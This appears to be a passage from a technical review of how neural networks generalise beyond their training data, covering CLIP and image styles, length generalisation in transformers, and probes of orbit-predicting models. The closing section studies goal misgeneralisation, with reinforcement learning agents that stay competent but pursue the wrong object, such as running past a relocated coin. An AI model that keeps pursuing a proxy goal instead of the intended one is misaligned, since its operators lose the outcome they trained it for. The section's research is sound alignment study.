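This does not establish that CLIP generalises to new styles, because the filter removed only the pictures closest to the test images. It could remove a sketch of a violin and leave thousands of other sketches in the training set. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles. They used classifiers to sort LAION pictures into natural photographs and renditions, left out ambiguous ones, and built one training set of about 57 million photographs and another of about 16 million renditions.

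Models trained only on photographs did much worse on sketches and renditions than models with the same architecture trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. A large part of CLIP's success on these tests therefore came from training on other pictures in the same styles. The paper calls the apparent generalisation an illusion, which is a little strong, since the photograph-only models still recognised some of the renditions.

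The two experiments also show why the choice of similarity measure matters so much for proteins, since filtering by nearest example and filtering by style gave opposite impressions of the same model. Škrinjar and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest complex, whereas Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues counted the members of a family, which is closer to measuring how well the training data cover a style.

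In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Elias Kempf and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on mixtures of styles while controlling which categories appeared in each. Training on a wider variety of styles helped with unseen styles. But models trained on sketches of only some categories could do worse on sketches of the remaining categories than models that had seen no sketches. Judging only by the number of sketches in the training data, one would have predicted the opposite. A plausible reason is that a network learns to associate a style with the categories it has seen in that style.

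Internet collections contain nearly every common image style, so researchers needed new tests for unfamiliar images. Fanfei Li and colleagues (2025) created LAION-C, which distorts photographs in six artificial ways chosen to be rare even on the internet. Current models, including large image-and-text models, found the distortions hard, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Training on varied pictures can therefore produce some robustness to distortions that are rare in the training data, even though much of CLIP's performance on sketches came from sketches in its training data.

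## Sequences longer than any seen in training

Experimenters can easily test a network on unfamiliar sequences by training it on short ones and testing it on longer ones, whereas images unfamiliar to a large model are hard to find. Researchers call success on this test length generalisation. The test is informative because many tasks have a procedure that works at every length. Column-by-column addition, for example, works for numbers of any size, whereas a rule tied to the training lengths may give correct answers in training and wrong ones on longer numbers.

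In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a one-layer language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the format 49+07=056. The network got 92 per cent of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 per cent. The training sums contained every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the network had already seen every calculation that a column of a longer sum could require.

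Training on both formats raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44 per cent, but the network still failed on true three-digit sums. One reason is that the training data did not determine how to compute the hundreds digit. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer is always the carry from the tens column. The rules "write the carry" and "add the hundreds digits and the carry" therefore give the same answer on every training example. On three-digit sums, the network scored the carry higher than the correct digit. Adding examples on which the two rules give different answers reversed this ranking, but adding the same amount of duplicated data did not. Even with the new examples, the network solved fewer than 5 per cent of the three-digit sums, because it made other errors.

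### Tokens, attention and position

Shintani's network is a transformer, as are most language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. Position $n$ produces a query $q_n$, and every position $t$ up to $n$ produces a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Each of these is the position's vector multiplied by a table of learned weights, and the tables are the same at every position. The score for position $t$ is $s_t=q_n\cdot k_t/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

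$$a_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{u\le n}e^{s_u}},\qquad \text{output}_n=\sum_{t\le n}a_t\,v_t.$$

One such calculation is called a head. A layer usually has several heads, followed by a small ordinary network that processes each position separately. Language models leave out the positions after $n$ because they learn to predict each token from the ones before it.

The formula works for sequences of any length, but shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the average. Designers therefore usually add a positional encoding, which makes the scores depend on where the tokens are.

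### Attending to the previous token

Suppose a head has to copy the token just before the current one, and the training sequences have at most 20 tokens.

One kind of encoding gives each position its own learned vector, which the network adds to the token's vector. Training can tune these vectors so that the query at position 20 matches the key at position 19, the query at 19 matches the key at 18, and so on. But if no training sequence is longer than 20 tokens, the vector for position 21 is never used in training, so the slope of the loss with respect to it is always zero and nothing learned about the first 20 positions affects it. It keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training penalises large weights.

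Rotary encoding (RoPE), which many language models use, rotates queries and keys instead. Take a query and a key with two entries each, and rotate the query by the angle $n\theta$ and the key by $t\theta$. Their dot product depends on the angle between them, which changes only with the offset $\delta=t-n$. Training can shift this angle by a fixed amount, so that the two line up exactly when $\delta=-1$. A real head has many such pairs of entries, each with its own speed $\theta_i$ and strength $r_i$, and up to a constant factor its average score is then

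$$s(\delta)=\sum_i r_i\cos\big((\delta+1)\,\theta_i\big).$$

At $\delta=-1$ every cosine equals 1, and for the usual speeds no other offset in the relevant range makes them all equal 1. The position $n$ does not appear in the formula, so the rule is the same at position 21 or 2,000 as at position 20.

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) proved both halves of this contrast and tested them on single heads trained on 8 to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, heads with rotary encoding copied the previous token correctly 83 per cent of the time. Heads with learned position vectors did so about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Neither stretching the trained vectors over a longer range nor reusing the last one helped. Anian Ruoss and colleagues had found in 2023 that numbering the training positions at random from a larger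 range does help. Like the random rotations in AlphaFold 3's training, this widens the training distribution enough to make the test inputs familiar.

The rotary heads had the right rule, since their attention peaked at the right offset in every run and at every length, but their accuracy still dropped to 83 per cent as sequences grew. This happened because each extra token adds a term to the sum in the softmax, which dilutes the weight on the right token. On the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted, that weight falls from about 0.87 at 16 tokens to 0.54 at 48.

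### Which rules carry over

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) turns this example into a theorem. Let $\kappa(d)$ be the score that a head gives to a token $d$ places back, and suppose $\kappa$ has one highest point, at $d=c$. From position $c$ onwards, the head attends most to the token $c$ places back, whatever the length of the sequence. Its success rate on positions beyond the training length therefore approaches 100 per cent if and only if the task requires the offset $c$ at all but a vanishing share of those positions. The encoding must also allow a score function that peaks at $c$ and solves the task at the training length.

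Attending to the previous token, or to the token five places back, meets the condition. Copying the first half of a sequence into the second half does not, because the required offset is half the length and grows with it. Neither does reversing a sequence, which needs a different offset at each position. With learned position vectors, by contrast, a head can attend to the first token at any length if all the untrained positions share one vector, but it cannot attend specifically to the previous token.

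The theorem also requires an encoding that lets attention scores peak in the right place. ALiBi, another relative encoding, lowers each score in proportion to distance, so a head that relies on ALiBi alone always gives the current token a higher score than the previous one.

Before training any transformer, Han and colleagues computed how well each rule should transfer, using only the encoding and the task. They then trained single-head networks on 35 combinations of encoding and task. The score perfectly separated the six combinations that generalised from the 29 that did not. An existing rule of thumb (relative encodings for fixed offsets, absolute ones for fixed positions) did about as well, so the theorem mainly explains a known pattern.

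The theorem covers only one head in one layer and treats attention as if it depended on position alone, which leaves out tasks such as sorting and addition. An ALiBi network with two layers and four heads per layer copied the previous token perfectly at three times the training length, although its computed score was zero. The theorem also leaves out score functions without a single peak, such as one that keeps rising with distance and so picks the first token at every length. Rotary encoding can imitate such a score over a long range, but fitting it at length 20 did not produce one. The share of new positions where it found the first token fell from 80 per cent at length 30 to 4 per cent at length 512.

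Rotary encoding guarantees only that offsets seen in training will work at new positions. Nevermann and Gros (2026) tested new offsets in *Distance generalization in transformers* by fixing the sequence length at 256 and varying the delay between a passage and its copy. Outside the training delays of 15 to 25, networks with rotary encoding did worst and those with no positional encoding did best. A network without positional encoding can still infer something about order, because each position has a different number of tokens before it.

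### Seven theories tested on the same tasks

Other theories aim to say what whole transformers can do, including those that use content. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven:

- Star-free, AC⁰ and TC⁰ compare transformers to standard classes of formal languages and circuits. TC⁰, the broadest of them, contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if their gates can count.
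- C-RASP is a small programming language based on counting, and its programs translate directly into transformers.
- MPC and BAPO measure how much information the positions must exchange.
- Sensitivity concerns which functions are hard to train.

They derived each theory's prediction for 19 kinds of task, then trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. For each task, they trained every combination of three network sizes and nine positional encodings five times. They counted a task as passed if at least one network scored 90 per cent or more at every input size, after correcting for guessing. In a separate experiment, they trained and tested networks on inputs of the same size.

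The table shows some of the results. In the majority task, the network decides whether at least half the bits are 1, and in the parity task, whether the number of 1s is odd. One-hop induction means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and giving the symbol after it, so the answer for "b d a c b" is d. Two-hop induction repeats the lookup from there. In the bracket tasks, the network predicts which brackets could legally come next at each point.

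| Task | Theories predicting "easy" | Learned at size 256 | Generalised from 32 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 of 7 | yes | yes |
| Parity | 3 of 7 | no | no |
| One-hop induction | 5 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Two-hop induction | 5 of 6 | no | no |
| Binary addition | 4 of 7 | no | no |
| Brackets of one type, depth up to 4 | 6 of 6 | yes | no |
| Brackets of one type, any depth | 3 of 6 | no | yes |
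| Finding a path in a graph | 0 of 6 | no | no |

Under a lenient pass mark, one-hop induction generalised in five of the 27 designs, and the task with brackets of any depth generalised in only one design, in one of its five networks. That design had no positional encoding. The same-size experiment used only rotary encoding, which may explain why the bracket task failed in that experiment. No single type of encoding worked for every task.

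Real attention can average over the whole input, so theories that assume each head picks out a single token wrongly predicted that majority would be hard. C-RASP models attention as counting, with no lookup by content, so it wrongly predicted that one-hop induction would be hard. Its predictions about length generalisation were still the most accurate, with 13 of 16 correct.

### Expressible and learnable

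Altabaa and colleagues found that "hard" predictions were much more reliable than "easy" ones. In the length tests, 27 of the 34 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 33 of the 68 "easy" ones. Part of this gap comes from the choice of tasks, because models failed on ten of the 16 kinds, which favours any theory that often predicts failure.

The gap also has a logical explanation. A task is expressible if some setting of the parameters solves it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. A sound proof that a task is not expressible therefore also shows that it is not learnable. A proof that a task is expressible often consists of hand-written weights, which gradient descent may never find. In some theories, "easy" means only that the theory does not rule the task out, which is weaker than a proof that the task is expressible.

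When trained on parity, the networks saw each of the 256 eight-bit strings about 2,000 times on average, yet they classified only 50 to 59 per cent of their own training examples correctly. A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain this, because a four-layer transformer has ample room to store 256 answers.

The sensitivity theory of Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin (2024) gives a better explanation. Flipping any bit changes the parity, but changes the majority only when the vote is almost tied. Hahn and Rofin showed that when a function is this sensitive to its input, a transformer that computes it is also sensitive to changes in its own parameters. The parameter settings that work are then isolated, narrow dips in the loss, which gradient descent is likely to miss. One could also have predicted that parity would be hard because star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP cannot express it, but that is probably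 not why these networks failed.

In another case, networks could not learn to tell whether a given edge appeared in a list of a graph's edges when training scored only the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues labelled every edge in the list as a match or not and put the question before the list. With these changes, the networks learned the task at almost every size, and one design generalised from size 32 to size 256. The same kind of network could therefore express the lookup all along, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the new order.

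### Whether these networks only interpolate

Neural networks can do well on inputs far outside their training set. The successes on majority and induction are examples, since a string of 256 bits is far outside a training set whose strings have at most 32. A simpler example is a ReLU network that continues a straight line beyond its data. Some people describe neural networks as interpolators, but these examples contradict that description if it means that networks do well only between their training inputs.

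A weaker version of the claim concerns the quantities that a network computes internally. The head that copies the previous token still uses the familiar offset of −1 at position 2,000, even though that position is new. For majority, attention can average the bits to get the share of 1s, which lies between 0 and 1 at every length. Longer strings are still harder because the network has to make finer distinctions within this familiar range. In random strings, the share typically differs from one half by about 9 percentage points at 32 bits but only 3 at 256.

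Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, made this idea into a proof for idealised transformers with one or two layers. Let $f$ be the learned function and $g$ the correct one, both of them transformers of this kind. For any long string $x$, they construct a short string $z$ that leads to nearly the same internal computation in both, for instance by keeping the proportions of the symbols that receive attention. If $f$ and $g$ agree on all short strings, then

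$$f(x)\approx f(z)\approx g(z)\approx g(x).$$

The proof also gives a training length that is sufficient for this. In one version, that length grows with the sixth power of the number of different symbols, so the result is more useful for comparing tasks than for choosing a training length.

A network that only interpolates in this sense can still have learned a procedure that works at any length. This sense of interpolation also makes it much harder to predict what a network will do from the claim that networks only interpolate, because one first has to know which internal quantities the network relies on. For example, Shintani's adder failed almost completely when it received familiar numbers in a slightly different format.

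### Pretrained models and written steps

Altabaa and colleagues also gave their tasks to five pretrained language models, none newer than March 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models reliably solved only two tasks at size 128: checking whether a string contains a particular bit, and checking whether an edge is in a list. Small transformers had failed to learn the edge task from final answers alone, but they had learned majority from scratch, which the pretrained models failed at. Both groups of models have roughly the same architecture, so the differences must come largely from data, size and training.

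Training a language model for longer can also make it worse at handling texts longer than those it was trained on. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, 2026) trained models with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Performance on the longer texts first improved and then declined as training continued. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the decline start earlier. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a model's internal values to zero during training, greatly reduced the decline.

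With dropout, a modified three-billion-parameter model could find a planted item in texts 64 times as long as its training texts. Vasylenko and colleagues had also restricted the model's rotary-encoding layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens, so those layers never had to handle an unfamiliar distance between tokens. Developers of large models usually avoid the problem by continuing training on long texts, so that the longer lengths are part of the training distribution.

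Writing intermediate steps changes the task. When Altabaa and colleagues turned on reasoning for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, it solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity. A transformer that writes intermediate tokens can in principle perform any computation, because it can read the tokens it has already written. But it still has to learn steps that work at greater lengths.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, showed that the form of the steps can strongly affect whether a transformer generalises to longer inputs. For parity, they trained small transformers to alternate between "even" and "odd", starting with "even" and stopping when the number of words exceeds the number of 1s in the input. The last word is the answer, so 1101 gives "even, odd, even, odd" and the answer is "odd". At each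 step the network only has to alternate and compare two counts, and majority also requires comparing counts. Networks trained on this format up to length 30 generalised to length 60, while networks trained on a more obvious format did not. These results come from the best three of 21 runs per format, chosen partly by their performance on longer inputs, so they may overstate how well a typical run generalises.

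Kraus and colleagues also proved a limit for an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with its examples. With a fixed set of symbols and standard positional encodings, writing out intermediate steps cannot guarantee that this learner will generalise to longer versions of any problem outside TC⁰. The limit disappears if the network can label each item with a unique marker, from a supply that grows with the problem. In practice, numbering the items in prompts generally made three pretrained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more accurate at evaluating logical formulas and tracking shuffled objects, and the gains grew with the length of the problem.

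## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the force law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet orbiting a star, both accounts predict the same positions. A network that predicts positions well may therefore have learned Kepler's geometry, Newton's force or some other method.

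### Good positions, bad forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions at regular intervals and divided each coordinate into about 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens. On new systems, the network predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Planets move little in one step, so a harder test compares the network with a rule that predicts no movement. The network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this rule's at one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps ahead.

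Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small new dataset) to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the force poorly at the others.

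They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its outputs. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not contain the distance. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that averaged the two training examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on the oracle's outputs gave Newton's law every time.

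The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could learn it only from the two labelled forces that Vafa and colleagues supplied for each test system. But the lack of mass information cannot explain the failure on our solar system, because the researchers had rescaled those forces so that the masses cancelled out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses do affect the motion, and the formula was again wrong. Three commercial language models from 2025 also mostly failed to fill in missing force values from ten true ones per system, although the prompt did not identify the values as forces.

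### The inductive bias probe

The force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues designed a broader test called the inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine all later motion, and together they make up the state of the system. A network that relies on this state should also rely on it when it learns something new from a few examples. The probe tests this in five steps:

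1. Create 100 small datasets. Each one contains 100 points on orbits, labelled with some linear function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each dataset.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs, and measure how similarly they treat any two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$. If $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the measure is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\frac1{100}\sum_D\big(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2.$$

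4. Calculate the same measure, $I^*(x_i,x_j)$, for a simple model fitted to the true states.
5. Group the pairs of inputs by $I^*$ and compare each group's average $\hat I$ with it.

If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics in this sense, the two measures would have matched. Instead, they differed greatly. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

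The probe tests only whether the network generalises to new inputs as a learner that used the state would. Many functions of the state can fit 100 examples, so the probe does not check whether the outputs on new inputs are correct.

### A line of squares and a board game

The probe is simpler when there are finitely many states. Vafa and colleagues labelled each state 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned copies of the model as before. One score measures how consistently the copies give the same answer for two inputs in the same state, and the other measures how well they separate inputs in different states. Both scores are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

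In the first task, a marker starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square, so a network that tracks the marker should treat them alike. A transformer trained on such sequences always chose a legal next move, but its two scores were only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

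The second task was the board game Othello, with the board as the state. The transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. Its scores were 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer not trained on Othello games.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks mainly distinguish boards by their legal moves. Many different boards allow the same moves, so training to predict the next move does little to make a network tell them apart. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The transformer also scored lower at separating boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63).

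They argue that the probe matters in practice because its scores correlate with performance on new Othello tasks, such as telling which player has more discs. They report correlations of up to 0.97 but don't show whether they are positive or negative. In a recalculation from their tables, higher probe scores went with worse performance, largely because one untrained network had an extreme score. The pretrained transformer identified the player with more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one, although the pretrained transformer had the lower overall probe score. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the board.

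### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the missing force law to design choices in the orbit experiment. The first was dividing the coordinates into bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

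Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for a direction in these vectors along which the coordinate increases steadily. The best direction had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The vectors preserved the rough order of the bins, but a circular orbit turned into four blurred clusters. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the error in this map followed

$$1-R^2\propto D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

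where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" on the grounds that calculating a force requires accurate distances. The figure of 0.86 describes only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the later layers must have recovered the positions for the network to predict them so accurately.

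The network can instead be given the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because a network predicting a long orbit has to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict well from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data they tried. Without noise, plain coordinates could be less accurate than bins when there was a lot of data, as there was in the original experiment.

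These changes made the network's predictions accurate, but it still did not represent the force precisely. How well it represented the force depended on how many past positions it could use.

### Two ways to find the next position

Liu and colleagues simulated single planets orbiting a fixed star. They set $GM=1$, where $M$ is the star's mass, and used a time step $\Delta t$ of 0.2. Let $\vec r_i=(x_i,y_i)$ be the planet's position relative to the star at step $i$, and $r_i$ its distance from the star.

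Kepler's method starts by fitting an ellipse to the past positions. Every ellipse with the star at a focus satisfies

$$r=p-e_xx-e_yy.$$

Here $p$ sets the size, and the vector $\vec e=(e_x,e_y)$ points towards the planet's closest approach to the star. Its length $e$ is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very elongated ellipse. Three past positions determine the three unknowns, and more positions help to average out noise. The half-lengths of the ellipse are then $a=p/(1-e^2)$ and $b=a\sqrt{1-e^2}$. Kepler also found that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If $\varphi_i$ is the planet's direction as seen from the star, the next position is therefore the point on the ellipse where

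$$\int_{\varphi_i}^{\varphi_{i+1}}r^2\,d\varphi=\int_{\varphi_{i-1}}^{\varphi_i}r^2\,d\varphi.$$

Newton's method needs only the last two positions and the star's pull:

$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{r_i^3}\,\vec r_i.$$

The first two terms repeat the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the star.

The two methods agree because an inverse-square force produces ellipses. Let $(v_x,v_y)$ be the planet's velocity and $h=xv_y-yv_x$, which is twice the area swept out per unit of time. Under such a force, $h$ stays constant, and so does the vector

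$$\vec e=\frac{(hv_y,\,-hv_x)}{GM}-\frac{\vec r}{r}.$$

Taking the dot product with $\vec r$ gives $\vec e\cdot\vec r=h^2/GM-r$, which is the equation of the ellipse with $p=h^2/GM$.

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is at $(1,0)$ and was at $(0.98007,-0.19867)$ one step earlier. Kepler's method puts it next at $(0.98007,0.19867)$ and Newton's at $(0.97993,0.19867)$. The difference of 0.00014 comes from the finite time step and shrinks rapidly as the step gets shorter.

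If a second body with a tenth of the star's mass passes through $(1.5,0)$ when the planet is at $(1,0)$, it pulls the planet outwards with a strength of $0.1/0.5^2=0.4$. This moves the planet's next position by $0.4\,\Delta t^2=0.016$, over a hundred times the difference between the two methods. A physicist using Newton's law would add a second force term, but Kepler's method has no force terms and assumes the planet stays on its ellipse, which no longer holds.

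A network trained on single planets would not add the term either, whichever method it had learned, because it has no input for the second body. The two kinds of network would differ mainly after the encounter, when the second body has moved away and the planet follows a new ellipse. A network that uses the last two positions should be accurate again almost at once, but one that fits an ellipse to a hundred positions would still be using points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would handle unfamiliar motion better.

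### The effect of context length

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out which method their networks had learned. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, fitted to match some quantity without changing the network. They probed many points inside each network and reported the best result for each quantity.

| Past positions available | Force, $R^2$ | Ellipse parameters, $R^2$ |
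|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. Longer contexts also gave lower prediction errors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse method being more resistant to noise, because it can average over many positions.

This may explain the original failure on the inductive bias probe. Given the star's mass, a planet's ellipse and its place on the ellipse determine its position and velocity, and vice versa. But the formulas are nonlinear, so a function that is simple in terms of position and velocity can be complicated in terms of the ellipse. A network could therefore represent everything in the Newtonian state and still do badly on a probe built from linear functions of that state.

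Networks can represent other regularities of orbits without representing forces. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated positions and velocities. The model's internal components followed Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to its frequency. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, and the exact value is −1.5.

### What a probe can establish

The two kinds of probe can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the trained transformer, leaving the transformer unchanged. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network.

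Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. All the fine-tuning examples in their replication had the same star mass, and after fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most tracked speed and distance less well. They call this erasure, although the correlations fell by only about 0.15. Their objection applies to the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but it applies less to the test on thousands of systems, because Vafa and colleagues describe drawing those stars' masses from a wide range.

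Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned more than it had before fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues tested this on a supernova simulation that none of their networks had learned to predict well. Linear probes for energy reached a correlation of at most about 0.2, while full fine-tuning reached 0.71.

The positive result has limits too. The best formula recovered from the linear probe was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover term made of sines, and the probe's correlation for Venus was only about 0.4.

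A more basic problem is that almost any accurate predictor makes the force easy to read. Internò and colleagues themselves derive a bound under which a linear probe's error is small if the network predicts well and the quantity does not depend too nonlinearly on the state. In the circular example, Kepler's method never calculates a force. Yet subtracting twice the current $x$ coordinate from the sum of the previous and next ones, then dividing by $\Delta t^2$, gives

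$$\frac{0.98007-2+0.98007}{0.04}\approx-0.997,$$

and the star's true pull is −1. A linear probe with access to these three positions could read the force almost perfectly from a network that only fits ellipses. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show that the short-context network uses the force to find the next position.

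This is a general weakness of probes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that a probe relies on with those that affect a language model's output. Removing features that only the probe used mostly changed the probe's reading, and it changed the model's output much less often than removing features that mattered to both.

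Better evidence comes from changing the quantity inside the network. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied transformers that predict the motion of a weight on a spring. They considered three numerical methods the networks might use. Probes could read the intermediate quantities of all three, so they also tested whether changing an intermediate quantity changed the output as it would under that method. In a simpler task, predicting $y=wx$ from examples, such an intervention on $w$ fully succeeded in only 4 of 25 networks.

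The same test would work for orbits. If a network uses Newton's method, increasing its internal value for the acceleration by some amount should shift its predicted next position by that amount times $\Delta t^2$. If the force is only a by-product of fitting an ellipse, the prediction should not shift this way.

### Whether the network discovered the law

If such a test showed that the short-context network does use the force, temporal locality, the restriction to the most recent positions, would have given it part of Newton's law. With only two positions available, the network must learn a function of the form $\vec r_{i+1}=g(\vec r_i,\vec r_{i-1})$. A spring, an inverse-cube force and many other laws also have this form, so the network would still have had to learn the inverse-square law from the data. Liu and colleagues stress this point when they describe their assumptions as simple and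 general.

But they chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. They could not have found this number by looking for the most accurate network, since longer contexts predicted better. A context of two also suits their simplified data, in which every star has the same mass. In the original data, the star's mass varies, so two positions do not determine the next one, and a network would need at least a third to infer how strongly the star pulls. Because they had already supplied the type of equation, the network could have learned on its own only how the force depends on distance.

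In 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's architecture.

More varied data could reduce how much the designer has to supply. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the research, Liu points out that fitting ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, whereas Newton's mechanics covers both. Training on both kinds of motion would penalise a network that only fits ellipses. It would also remove the need for a strict limit on context length, which Liu considers undesirable for tasks that require consistency over long periods, such as generating video.

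## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong object

The networks described so far learned from examples with correct answers. A network that plays a game usually learns without such answers, through reinforcement learning. Its designers specify only a reward, a number that the game gives for certain events, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward.

### Reward and policy

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, and its policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does. In a maze game, a policy network might take a picture of the maze and output a probability for each of four moves. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$, written $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

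After some episodes, the training algorithm changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and $A_t$ measures how much better the results were than expected after that action. Actions become more probable when their results are better than expected and less probable when the results are worse. The network has one output that chooses the actions, called the actor, and another that predicts the expected results, called the critic. Most of the agents in this section learned with PPO, a version of this method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

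Reward affects the policy only through these updates. When a trained agent meets a coin in an unfamiliar place, its response depends on the function it has already learned.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, treat reinforcement learning as a case of fitting a function where, as usual, the training data are consistent with more than one function. Unlike in ordinary fitting, the agent's own actions affect which inputs it sees. In one of their games, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, a situation it had little experience with. Its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

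### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so there are always new ones for testing.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

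Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent on out-of-distribution inputs but pursues something other than what the reward was meant to teach. It can be more harmful than a loss of competence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck and earned about zero reward. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly.

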